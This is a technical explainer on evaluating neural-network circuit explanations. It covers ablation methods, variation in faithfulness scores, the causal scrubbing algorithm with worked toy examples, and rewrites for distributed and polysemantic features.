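Li and Janson object that resampling both removes information about the current input, which they call deletion, and inserts misleading information, which they call "spoofing". Suppose that a model must name one of three equally common sports. If it has no information about the athlete and gives each sport a probability of one third, its loss is 1.10. If a resampled activation instead makes it assign 98% probability to a randomly chosen sport and 1% to each of the others, its average loss is 3.08, although it is still right a third of the time. Deletion accounts for 1.10 of that loss, and spoofing accounts for the other 1.98.

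A real circuit shows a similar effect. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested a circuit that the language model Pythia-2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it scored about 33%, the same as guessing. When they resampled activations instead, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the replacements always came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

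Resampling can also give later layers combinations of activations that never normally occur, because it preserves the distribution of each part's activations but not how they vary together. Suppose that two heads both encode the language of a text. If a researcher resamples only one of them, its activation may correspond to French while the other's still corresponds to English. A rise in loss may then reflect this conflict rather than the missing information.

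The result also depends on the pool of inputs that supplies the replacements. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that, for the prompt "The Colosseum is in", replacement activations from "The Louvre is in" reveal which parts of the network handle the landmark, whereas those from an Italian version of the prompt reveal which parts handle the language. Replacing an activation has no effect if it is the same on both prompts. They advise researchers to use small differences between prompts when looking for a circuit, and a pool that varies everything in the explanation when confirming one.

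Gao and colleagues give an example of what a narrow pool misses. In one of their tasks, the model had to track whether a variable held a set or a string. They paired each prompt with one that had the same variable name but the other type. Swapping activations within a pair never changed the name, so the test did not cover the part of the circuit that copies it. Circuits scored well on this test more easily, but the researchers found them unsatisfying.

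However, the choice of pool does not always change the explanation. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of altering the inputs to ESM-3, a protein model, when searching for the circuits that detect repeated sequences. The choice of method affected the size of the circuits more than the mechanism they revealed.

### Optimal ablation

To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson start from a different question: how well could the model have done without the part? The replacement must not depend on the current input, or it could give away information. Among the constants that meet this condition, they choose the one that keeps the ablated model closest to the original:

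a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x; A = a), M(x))

Here L measures the difference between the two outputs. The researchers start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the current input can give a lower average loss than a*. Resampling, for example, uses many values of a, and its loss is the average of the losses that those values give. None of those losses is lower than the loss under a*, so their average isn't either. Li and Janson conclude that any loss under zero, mean or resampling ablation beyond the loss under a* is spoofing.

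When single heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small were ablated on the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation for the median head or MLP was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. For circuits of 1,000 connections, the lowest loss found with optimal ablation was 62% lower than with mean ablation, 88% lower than with resampling and 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation.

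Optimal ablation minimises loss by design, so low loss alone does not make it the better test. Better evidence comes from a study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, in which Li and Janson hid the subject of a sentence and then restored activations to see which ones brought back the answer. When they hid the subject with noise, restoring the best group of five attention layers at the end of the prompt recovered 20% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7% on average. When they used an optimal constant instead, the figures were 43% and 1.7%, which distinguishes the layers that matter from the others much more clearly.

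Optimal ablation would still miss M2 in the three-module example, because it can set M2 to zero, and the network then does almost as well as before. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question of whether the network can do well without M2. Redwood Research wants to know whether the network uses information from M2 when it runs normally, and it does. Redwood's question is more relevant to testing an explanation of how a network works, although some of the effect that resampling measures comes from spoofing.

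### How much circuit scores change

Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier studies of circuits each used a different procedure. They tested the indirect-object circuit with several procedures. The original score of 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit used them. Replacing individual connections instead gave a median well above 100%, even though this method matches the proposed circuit more closely. Resampling whole heads gave lower scores than averaging them, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

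A circuit's score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave the indirect-object circuit a substantially higher score. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

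Later work confirms that the replacement matters. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same circuits with three kinds of ablation, on a scale where 0% is the fully ablated model and 100% is the untouched one. Their second task is to predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function:

| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
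| Indirect object, found by hand | 95.6% | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| Indirect object, found by a search algorithm (402 connections) | 116.7% | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| Python documentation, found by hand | 101.7% | 76.5% | 99.8% |
| Python documentation, found by a search algorithm (129 connections) | 72.9% | 91.8% | 100.6% |

Resampling is the strictest test for both of the circuits found by hand, but not for the other two. A circuit can also score well overall but fail to reproduce most of the model's errors. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences, and the circuit found by hand reproduced only 10% of those errors under optimal ablation and 15% under mean ablation. It reproduced 41% under resampling, but partly because it made more mistakes overall. It matched only 91% of the model's correct answers under resampling, compared with over 99% under the other two methods.

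A circuit that works under one kind of ablation can fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes models that were trained further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, then tested with resampling. When the researchers switched to mean ablation, Python documentation circuits in two of the models scored 0%, while one in a third model still scored 92%. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) suggests that such shifts may happen because each replacement creates a different environment for the remaining parts.

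Other conclusions depend less on the choice of replacement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits of heads and MLPs from five models on six tasks, first with zero ablation and then with mean ablation. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, and the main findings held under both. But Li and Subramani removed the circuit rather than everything around it, and they did not try resampling, so their result does not contradict the others.

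Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". They illustrate this with a tiny transformer built by hand to calculate the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. An earlier study had judged three search algorithms that use resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on single connections and compared all three with the resampling circuit, each recovered it perfectly.

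## How causal scrubbing turns a hypothesis into a test

Resampling one part of a network tests only the claim that the part carries no information the behaviour needs. An explanation of a network consists of many claims about which parts matter, what each one represents and where it gets its information. In causal scrubbing, the researcher writes these claims in a fixed format. An algorithm then works out which activations should be interchangeable if the claims are true, swaps all of them in the same run, and measures how well the network still performs.

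### The formal hypothesis

The researcher begins by stating the behaviour as a number, the average of a function f over a dataset D. Usually f is the loss, so it contains both the model and the comparison with the correct answer y:

f(x, y) = loss(model(x), y)

The choice of D determines which behaviour is being studied. To study induction, for instance, a researcher could restrict D to texts that break off where a repeated pattern should continue. The function f can be something other than a loss. For a neuron that seems to detect curves in images, f could measure how closely the neuron's activation follows the angle of the curve.

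A hypothesis about the behaviour has three parts, (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph of f. It must be extensionally equal to f, which means that it gives the same output as f on every input in D.
- I is the interpretation graph, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things that a person can name.
- c is the correspondence, which assigns a node of G to each node of I.

The correspondence c must send different nodes of I to different nodes of G, and wherever I has an edge, G must have an edge between the corresponding nodes. Each graph has one input node and one output node, and c must match input with input and output with output. The nodes of G with a counterpart in I are the important nodes. According to the hypothesis, the other nodes do not matter for the behaviour. Because G only has to give the same outputs as the network, researchers often rewrite the network before stating a hypothesis,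 for example by splitting a sum into its terms.

A small model, simplified from an example by Redwood Research, shows how this works. Its input is three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. The model correctly outputs whether x1 or x2 exceeds 3. Node A computes whether x1 exceeds 3, node B computes whether x2 does, and node C computes whether x3 is even. Node D receives all three results and outputs "true" if A or B is true, whatever C is. The function f is 0 when D's output is correct and 1 when it isn't, so its average is the model's error rate, which is 0 here.

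The true hypothesis has a node A′ that computes "x1 > 3", a node B′ that computes "x2 > 3", and a node D′ that computes "A′ or B′". The correspondence matches A′ to A, B′ to B, and D′ to D. C has no counterpart, so it is unimportant under this hypothesis. The correct answer and the final comparison appear in both graphs.

### Which activations are interchangeable

The correspondence pairs nodes, but the hypothesis doesn't specify which of A's activations stand for "true". In a real network, each activation might be a vector of several hundred numbers. The hypothesis uses A′ only to sort the inputs into classes by its value. The inputs (5, 6, 2) and (4, 1, 3) belong to the same class at A′, because x1 exceeds 3 in both. If the hypothesis is correct, A's activation on one should work equally well on the other. A′ sorts the 216 possible inputs into two classes of 108. D′ sorts them into 162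 inputs for which the answer is "true" and 54 for which it is "false".

The names of the classes have no effect on the test. If A′ computed "x1 is at most 3" instead, and D′ changed to match, the classes and the score would stay the same. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test therefore checks a weaker claim than "A represents whether x1 exceeds 3". Redwood still considers the test meaningful, though unable to rule out every wrong hypothesis.

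The classes permit two kinds of swap. An important node may take its activation from any input that gives the node's counterpart in I the same value as the current input does. An unimportant node may take its activation from any input, because the hypothesis does not link its value to the behaviour.

Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist" because it allows every swap it does not rule out. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps and so is easier to refute. For example, a researcher could explain the small model with D′ alone, a single node that computes "x1 or x2 exceeds 3". This hypothesis is true, but it only allows swapping D's whole activation between inputs with the same answer. Adding A′ and B′ also allows swapping the activations of A and B separately, which tests how the model arrives at the answer.

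### Giving every path its own input

One part of a network may affect some later parts but not others. For instance, a researcher might hypothesize that only one later layer uses a head's output, although the residual stream carries that output to every later layer. To test this, the researcher must change the head's output for the other layers but not for that one. An ordinary computational graph does not allow this, because each node has only one activation per run.

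Treeification solves the problem by copying nodes until every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

G(x) = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x occurs four times in this formula, once for each path. A path can skip both layers, pass through either one, or pass through both. Treeification gives each occurrence its own name:

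G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

If all four inputs are the same, G_T gives the same output as G. Suppose a researcher believes f₁ does not use the output of f₀. Changing x₃ alone tests this belief, because x₃ affects only what f₁ receives from f₀. Replacing f₀'s activation in the original graph would also change f₀'s direct contribution to the output.

The treeified version of the small model has four copies of the input. Three feed A, B and C, and the fourth supplies the correct answer. Replacing a node's activation in a treeified model is the same as replacing every copy of the input that feeds into that node. A scrubbed run is therefore an ordinary run of the treeified model in which the copies of the input differ.

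### The algorithm

The algorithm works backwards from the output. Whenever it needs an activation, it picks a random input from all those that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and then does the same for whatever that activation depends on:

```
scrub(n, x):             # n is a node of I, x an input
    if n is the input node:
        return x
    r = a random input from D
    for each node p that feeds into c(n) in G:
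        if p = c(q) for some q that feeds into n in I:
            x' = a random input from D with q(x') = q(x)
            value[p] = scrub(q, x')
        else:
            value[p] = p's activation on r
    return the output of c(n), given these values

scrubbed loss = average of scrub(output node, x)
                over random inputs x from D
```

The algorithm does not have to build the whole tree in advance, because it follows one path at a time. Here is one run on the small model with the true hypothesis:

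1. The algorithm picks (5, 2, 1) as the reference input. The correct answer is "true", because 5 exceeds 3.
2. The output node needs the correct answer and D's activation, and both are important. The algorithm takes the correct answer from a random input whose answer is also "true". For D, it picks a random input on which D′ is true, such as (1, 6, 4).
3. D needs the activations of A, B and C. On (1, 6, 4), A′ is false and B′ is true. For A, the algorithm therefore picks a random input whose x1 is at most 3, such as (2, 5, 5), and A outputs "false". For B, it picks one whose x2 exceeds 3, such as (3, 4, 6), and B outputs "true". C is unimportant, so its activation comes from any random input, such as (6, 1, 2).
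4. D combines "false" and "true" into "true". This matches the correct answer, so the error is 0.

On the reference input, A was true and B was false. The scrubbed run reversed these values, which the hypothesis permits because D′ is true either way. The intermediate activations may change a lot as long as the result stays the same.

The error is also 0 for every other reference input. A and B always give the values that A′ and B′ have on the input picked for D, so D gives the value that D′ has on that input. D′ has the same value on the reference input, and that value is the correct answer. The scrubbed loss is therefore 0, the same as the model's own loss.

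### A false hypothesis

Now suppose a researcher believes only x1 matters. The new interpretation graph has a node A′ that computes "x1 > 3" and a node D′ that repeats A′. B no longer has a counterpart, so it now counts as unimportant, like C, and both take their activations from the same random input.

In a scrubbed run, A still gives the correct value for the reference input's x1. B's value has nothing to do with the reference input, and is true half the time. D, which is part of the real model, still combines the two and outputs "true" if either is true. There are four equally likely kinds of reference input:

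| x1 > 3? | x2 > 3? | Correct answer | Scrubbed output | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | Always true | 0 |
| Yes | No | True | Always true | 0 |
| No | Yes | True | True half the time | 1/2 |
| No | No | False | True half the time | 1/2 |

The scrubbed loss is the average of the last column:

(0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 4 = 1/4

The model's own loss is 0, so the test detects that the hypothesis is wrong. All the errors occur when x1 is at most 3, which would help the researcher find what the hypothesis is missing.

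The interpretation graph also has an error rate of 1/4, because "x1 > 3" is the wrong answer whenever only x2 exceeds 3. But it never outputs "true" when the correct answer is "false", whereas half of the scrubbed model's errors are of this kind. Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation graph only to determine which swaps to make, and the output always comes from the real network. The interpretation graph doesn't need to be right about the task. If it gives a wrong answer on some inputs, the hypothesis implies that the model gets those inputs wrong too.

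### Loss recovered

Redwood Research regards the gap between the scrubbed loss and the model's own loss as a reasonable proxy for faithfulness. To judge whether a gap of 1/4 is large, Redwood uses a baseline, which is the loss after shuffling, when each of the model's outputs is compared with the correct answer to a randomly chosen input. This baseline corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs.

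In the example, the model outputs "true" 3/4 of the time, and the correct answer is also "true" 3/4 of the time. After shuffling, the two are independent. They disagree if the output is "true" and the answer "false", or the other way round:

(3/4 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 3/4) = 3/8

Loss recovered places the scrubbed loss on a scale from the baseline, at 0%, to the untouched model, at 100%:

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − baseline loss) / (model loss − baseline loss) × 100%

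For the false hypothesis this gives:

(1/4 − 3/8) / (0 − 3/8) = (−1/8) / (−3/8) = 1/3

The hypothesis that only x1 matters therefore recovers about 33% of the loss, and the true hypothesis recovers 100%.

Loss recovered can fall outside the range from 0% to 100%, so it is not a true fraction. It is negative if the scrubbed model does worse than shuffling, and it exceeds 100% if the scrubbed model does better than the original. It also depends on the baseline. In the example, a model that always answers "true" has an error rate of 1/4, and with that model as the baseline, the false hypothesis recovers 0%. Chan and colleagues describe the percentage as an aid for comparing losses, and point out that shuffling gives a higher loss than a well-calibrated guess made without information.

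Using the shuffled loss as the baseline can make a poor hypothesis look good when the model is confident. Suppose that a model chooses between two equally common answers and always gives the right one a probability of 99.99%. Its loss is 0.0001. After shuffling, it gives the wrong answer that probability half the time, and the loss rises to about 4.61. If scrubbing removes all the model's information about the input, the model gives each answer a probability of one half, and its loss is only 0.69. The hypothesis then recovers 85% of the loss, although the scrubbed model does no better than chance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn of this effect for a similar measure. They suggest taking the baseline loss from a model that gives every answer the same probability, or from one that predicts each answer according to how common it is.

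A few months after the method was published, one of its developers wrote in a comment that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these percentages. Researchers can still use them to rank hypotheses about the same behaviour, as long as the dataset and baseline stay the same. They are much less useful for deciding whether a single hypothesis is good enough.

The score is also based on an average, so the scrubbed model doesn't have to match the original's output on each input. Chan and colleagues chose this deliberately, because part of what a network does may be noise, and a test that compared whole output distributions would require an explanation of the noise too. Even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would then need a detailed explanation.

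### Why all the swaps happen at once

Causal scrubbing makes every permitted swap in the same run because testing swaps one at a time can miss errors. Each swap should be harmless on its own if the hypothesis is true, but a hypothesis that wrongly treats two duplicate parts as unimportant may also pass both single tests and fail only when the two are swapped together. Making all the swaps together also gives the whole explanation one score, whereas separate tests would give a long list of effects with no obvious way to combine them.

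Most tests of a circuit replace only the activations outside it, but causal scrubbing also replaces activations inside it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the method as an intervention on every connection in the network. Connections outside the circuit carry activations from random inputs, while those inside carry activations from inputs that share the relevant value. A circuit that contains all the right parts can therefore still fail the test if the hypothesis is wrong about what those parts represent.

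This is a demanding standard. Gao and colleagues say that even the circuits in their weight-sparse models do not fully meet it.

### Why unimportant inputs share a sample

When several unimportant nodes feed into the same node, the algorithm takes all their activations from one random input (r in the pseudocode). If each had its own random input, the score would depend on how the researcher had drawn the graph. For example, a researcher can draw an attention layer with 12 heads as one node or as 12. The heads' outputs would all come from the same text if the layer were one node, but from 12 different texts if each head were its own node.

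Giving unimportant nodes separate random inputs can produce very different results from giving them a shared one. Suppose an unimportant term e varies around zero with a variance of 4. If e is a single node, resampling it keeps the variance at 4. A researcher could also write e as two nodes that each contribute e/2. If each node gets a separate random input, the variance of their sum is only 4/4 + 4/4 = 2, so the later layers receive less noise than they normally do. If the nodes share an input, the two halves always add up to a value that e takes on some input, and the variance is 4 again.

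Unimportant nodes share a replacement input if they feed into the same node, and otherwise have separate ones. This is only a convention, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead use the same replacement input for every unimportant path in the network. More independent sampling permits more swaps, so it makes the hypothesis more specific.

### The maximum-entropy theorem

Because a scrubbed run is a run of the treeified model on several different inputs, the algorithm defines a probability distribution over lists of inputs, with one input for each path. Chan and colleagues characterise this distribution in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random quantity is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

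H = −Σ p log₂ p

The theorem applies once the hypothesis has been completed, so that every node of G has a counterpart in I, and both graphs have been treeified. An unimportant node's counterpart has the same value on every input, which permits any swap. In normal use, when all the copies of the input are the same, each node of I receives its incoming values with certain joint probabilities. For instance, D′ receives "true" from both A′ and B′ a quarter of the time. Many distributions over lists of inputs preserve these joint probabilities at every node. According to the theorem, the scrubbed distribution is the one with the highest entropy, so scrubbing keeps the relationships in the hypothesis and makes everything else as random as possible.

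One of the proof's two parts shows that scrubbing preserves the joint probabilities. The algorithm draws a reference input from D and then replaces it with a random member of the same class, which does not change how often any input occurs. In the example, x1 exceeds 3 half the time, and 4, 5 and 6 are then equally likely, so each still occurs one sixth of the time. The same holds at every later step, so each node receives its incoming values from an input that follows D.

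The other part shows that no distribution with these joint probabilities has higher entropy. It works backwards through the tree from the output, one node at a time. Take a node with incoming values X and output Y, and let Z be the values on all the other branches that the argument has reached so far. Because X determines Y, the following holds for any distribution:

H(X, Z) = H(X) + H(Y, Z) − H(Y) − I(X; Z | Y)

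The last term is the information that X and Z still share once Y is known, and it can't be negative. The joint probabilities fix H(X) and H(Y), and H(Y, Z) is as large as possible by the previous step. H(X, Z) is therefore largest when the last term is zero. Scrubbing makes it zero because the algorithm picks the input that supplies X based only on Y. Repeating the argument at every node leads back to the inputs. If the number of possible inputs is finite, only one distribution reaches the maximum.

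In the example, the correct answer is "true" 3/4 of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Scrubbing under the true hypothesis preserves all 0.81 bits of information that the inputs feeding A and B together share with the input that supplies the correct answer, so the model can always be right. Scrubbing under the hypothesis that only x1 matters preserves only 0.31 bits, because it makes B's input independent of the answer.

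### The cost of following every path

In an ordinary run, a network computes each activation once, and every later part reuses it. The scrubbing algorithm cannot reuse activations because it picks a new input each time it reaches an important node. It visits the node once for each path from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph.

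If each stage of an interpretation graph affects the next through two separate nodes, every stage doubles the number of paths. Ten stages give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through or skip each of the 24 attention and MLP layers, which makes about 16.8 million paths before counting separate heads or token positions.

The amount of computation depends mainly on I, not on the size of the network. Unimportant nodes need only an ordinary run on a random input, however many nodes feed into them, so a simple hypothesis about a large model can take little computation to test. But detailed hypotheses, which causal scrubbing can test and simpler methods cannot, take the most. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls the method impractical for hypotheses that are even somewhat complicated. The search algorithm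 in that paper avoids the problem by testing only hypotheses in which each connection either matters completely or does not matter at all. All the unimportant connections then take their activations from the same second input, so each test is quick, but such a hypothesis makes no claim about what an important part represents.

### What a hypothesis cannot express

Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs that agree exactly on the value of a node in I. Redwood Research considers it inconsistent to require exact agreement when researchers in practice accept hypotheses that recover less than 100% of the loss.

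Exact matching works badly for continuous features. Suppose part of a network encodes how positive a film review is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reviews with values of 0.731 and 0.732 should be almost interchangeable, but the algorithm will not swap their activations. If no two reviews have exactly the same value, each review can only replace itself, and the claim about this part goes untested. The researcher could sort the values into bands, such as 0.7 to 0.8, but the hypothesis would then treat 0.701 and 0.799 as equal and 0.799 and 0.801 as different, which is probably not how the network works.

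Rare properties cause the same difficulty even when they match exactly. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web text probably contains only one such text. If the hypothesis predicts that the model would behave the same way on any text with this property, the algorithm can only draw the original again, which leaves the activation unchanged. The data can't test this claim, and the claim doesn't lower the hypothesis's score, so a high score may partly reflect a lack of matching inputs. Researchers can avoid this if they can generate new texts with the required property instead of searching for them in the dataset.

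Redwood Research also experimented with a generalised version in which a hypothesis gives each swap a probability instead of allowing or forbidding it. Two reviews with similar values could then replace each other often, and two with very different values rarely or never. Researchers could also search for good hypotheses by gradient descent, because the probabilities can be adjusted in small steps. However, there are several ways to combine two such hypotheses into one, and Redwood Research found no obvious reason to prefer any of them.

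## Writing hypotheses about mechanisms spread across many neurons

Causal scrubbing swaps whole nodes of the computational graph G. G only has to be extensionally equal to f, so a researcher may first rewrite the network's computation and then state a hypothesis about the rewritten parts. The hypothesis can then describe a variable represented across many neurons, or a neuron with two functions, which would be impossible if every node had to be a neuron or an attention head.

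### Four ways to rewrite the graph

In a distributed representation, a variable lies in a direction that involves several neurons, and no single neuron carries it alone. For example, later layers might add the activations of two neurons and treat a sum of 6 as "plural". The activations might be 4 and 2 on one plural text, and 1 and 5 on another. If each neuron is its own node, scrubbing may take the first activation from one of these texts and the second from the other. The sum is then 9 (from 4 and 5) or 3 (from 1 and 2), and the test fails even though the pair does represent "plural". The researcher can avoid this by combining the two neurons into one node, so that scrubbing always swaps their activations together.

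A more specific claim is that only the sum matters. To test it, the researcher splits the pair into a part along the direction (1, 1) and a remainder:

(4, 2) = (3, 3) + (1, −1)

Under this hypothesis, the first term is important and the remainder is not. Suppose scrubbing takes the remainder from a text with activations (7, 1), which split into (4, 4) + (3, −3). Adding this remainder to the original first term gives (3, 3) + (3, −3) = (6, 0). Both activations have changed, but their sum is still 6. The same split works for any number of neurons and any subspace. Redwood Research used it to test which direction carries a count in a model that checks parentheses. The researcher has to propose the subspace, though learned rotations can help find it.

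Polysemantic neurons require a different rewrite. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, one later node may use it to recognise animals and another to recognise vehicles. The researcher puts two copies of the neuron in G, one for each later node, and pairs them with different nodes of I. Scrubbing then swaps the animal copy's activation between pictures that agree on whether they show a cat, and the vehicle copy's activation between pictures that agree on whether they show a car. The animal copy may therefore take its activation from a picture of a car. If the later node responds to that activation as it would to a cat, the loss rises, which shows that the two uses are less separate than the hypothesis implies.

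The fourth rewrite splits an activation into a predicted value and an error:

A(x) = φ(x) + [A(x) − φ(x)]

Here φ is any formula that the researcher proposes for the activation. Scrubbing keeps the prediction for the current input and adds the error from a random input. For example, suppose a neuron computes the number of positive words in a review minus the number of negative words, but the researcher believes that it only counts positive words. On a review with three positive and two negative words, the activation is 1, the prediction is 3 and the error is −2. If the random review has five negative words, its error is −5 and the scrubbed activation is 3 − 5 = −2. Later layers then receive a value with the wrong sign, so omitting negative words from φ reduces accuracy.

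This rewrite is especially useful for continuous features, where two reviews rarely have exactly the same value of φ. The researcher doesn't need to find such a match, because swapping the error already tests the claim. Redwood Research considers swapping the error more informative than setting it to zero, for the same reasons it prefers resampling elsewhere.

The freedom to rewrite the graph also permits useless hypotheses. For example, a lookup table that lists the output for every input is extensionally equal to the network. Similarly, if a model never makes a mistake, its loss is 0 on every input, so the constant 0 is a legitimate rewrite of f. A hypothesis about that constant gets a perfect score but explains nothing about the model. Causal scrubbing tests only the hypothesis about the rewritten graph, so the researcher has to judge whether that graph still describes a mechanism.

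### One neuron that carries two features

Redwood Research shows how to handle polysemantic neurons with a model that has a single neuron and two inputs, u and v. The inputs are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model has to predict the target y, and its output is ŷ:

y = au² + bv²

ŷ = (cu + dv)² + e

The task fixes a and b, and training adjusts c, d and e to minimise the average of (y − ŷ)². If c and d are both non-zero, the neuron represents both features. This is a small example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

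To put numbers on this, let a and b be 1, and let each input be 0 on 24 occasions out of 25 and otherwise +5 or −5 with equal probability. The best values of c and d are about 0.96, but setting them to 1 and e to 0 keeps the arithmetic simple. Expanding the square gives

ŷ = u² + v² + 2uv

The first two terms sum to the target. The third is interference, which is 0 unless both features are active. If u and v are both 5, the target is 50 and the model outputs 100. If u is 5 and v is −5, they cancel inside the neuron, and the model outputs 0 instead of 50. The error is 50 in both cases, which gives a loss of 2,500. Both features are active on one input in 625, so the average loss is 2,500 / 625 = 4.

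A model that ignored v would do much worse. Its best prediction for v² would be the average, 1, which gives a loss of 24. Sharing the neuron reduces the loss because the features are rarely active together. If each were active half the time, with the same variance, ignoring v would give a loss of only 1, while a neuron that weighted both features equally would give a loss of at least 1.33.

The hypothesis is that u² and v² matter and the interference is noise. Scrubbing takes u² from an input with the same u², v² from an input with the same v², and the interference from a random input, (u′, v′). The scrubbed output is u² + v² + 2u′v′. Its error, 2u′v′, is ±50 on one run in 625, so the average loss is still 4, but the errors fall on different inputs. When u and v are both active, the original model is always wrong by 50, while the scrubbed model is almost always right. On inputs that the original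 gets exactly right, the scrubbed model is sometimes wrong by 50.

A hypothesis that leaves out one of the features scores much lower:

| Hypothesis | Terms that match the current input | Average loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron carries u and v, with random interference | u² and v² | 4 | 100% |
| The neuron carries only u | u² | 52 | 50% |
| The output is unrelated to the input (baseline) | none | 100 | 0% |

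The test can therefore distinguish a neuron with two features from a neuron with one, which swapping the neuron's whole activation cannot do.

### When the interference has structure

Drawing the interference at random leaves the loss unchanged only if the interference acts as noise for the rest of the model. A second unit might instead detect when both features are active and contribute −uv, cancelling half of the interference. The model's error would then be 2uv − uv = uv, and its loss would be 1. If a researcher keeps the correction tied to the current input but still draws the interference at random, the error becomes 2u′v′ − uv. The two terms no longer offset each other, so the loss rises to 4 + 1 = 5.

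The rise in loss from 1 to 5 shows that the interference and the correction belong in the same node. Combining them restores the loss to 1, because scrubbing then draws both from the same input. But separate sampling can also lower the loss by averaging out errors, so a good score does not guarantee that the grouping is right.

Causal scrubbing can test a proposed split into clean terms and noise, but it does not find one. In the toy model, the split follows from algebra. For a real MLP, Redwood Research would make a separate copy of the neurons that compute each feature and treat what is left over as error. The explanation may then become as large as the model would be if it had a separate unit for every feature. For example, a single squared neuron that carries 100 features expands into 100 clean terms and 4,950 products of two different features. The researcher can put all the products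 into one error node, but still has to describe the 100 clean terms. Redwood Research found it hard to see how to avoid this.

### Sparse features as nodes

Since 2022, researchers have developed ways to propose such splits automatically. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made the result part of the computational graph:

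activation = Σ (feature strength × feature direction) + constant + error

The error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Because the researchers keep the error as a node, the rewritten graph gives exactly the same output as the network. This is the same split into prediction and error as before, except that the prediction comes from training.

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". In the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes of the rewritten graph accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Crowdworkers also rated the features in Pythia as easier to interpret than the neurons.

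However, the comparison makes the features look better than they are, because some of the nodes are error terms, each a whole vector that can carry far more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream error terms, performance dropped severely, so those errors were not noise. Removing the attention and MLP error terms did less damage. A hypothesis that treated all the errors as unimportant would therefore probably fail a scrubbing test.

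The circuits that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand were smaller still, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's performance. The scores come from mean ablation of everything outside the circuit, and they leave out the first third of the circuit's layers. They show that the nodes matter, but they don't test the labels people gave them.

### Pieces of the weights as nodes

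A sparse autoencoder splits up the results of a computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split up the weights that perform it. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices plus a remainder:

W = w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures the incoming activation's component along one direction, r, and outputs that amount along another direction, w. A piece can involve many neurons or several attention heads. Adding the remainder Δ makes the sum exact, so the rewritten network is again extensionally equal to the original.

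A helper network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece and every token. During training, the researchers multiply each piece by a number between g and 1 and require the model's output to stay nearly the same. An importance of 1 therefore leaves a piece unchanged, and an importance of 0 allows it to be shrunk by any amount or removed. Another part of the training objective pushes the importances down, so that as few pieces as possible count as necessary. Because this method weakens parts of the weights instead of replacing activations, researchers also don't have to choose between zero, mean and resampled activations.

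Removing all the unimportant pieces together would be a much weaker test. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a decomposition that is pure memorisation. It has a separate piece for every text in the dataset, which reproduces the model's output on that text, and all the other pieces are declared unimportant there. Removing the others together gives a perfect score, although the pieces have nothing to do with how the model works. Leaving some of the others in place would disturb the output and so show that the decomposition is wrong.

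Bushnaq and colleagues cannot try every combination, so they use one sample with amounts chosen at random and another in which an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and got about 10,000 active pieces. On average, 205 of these mattered for any one token.

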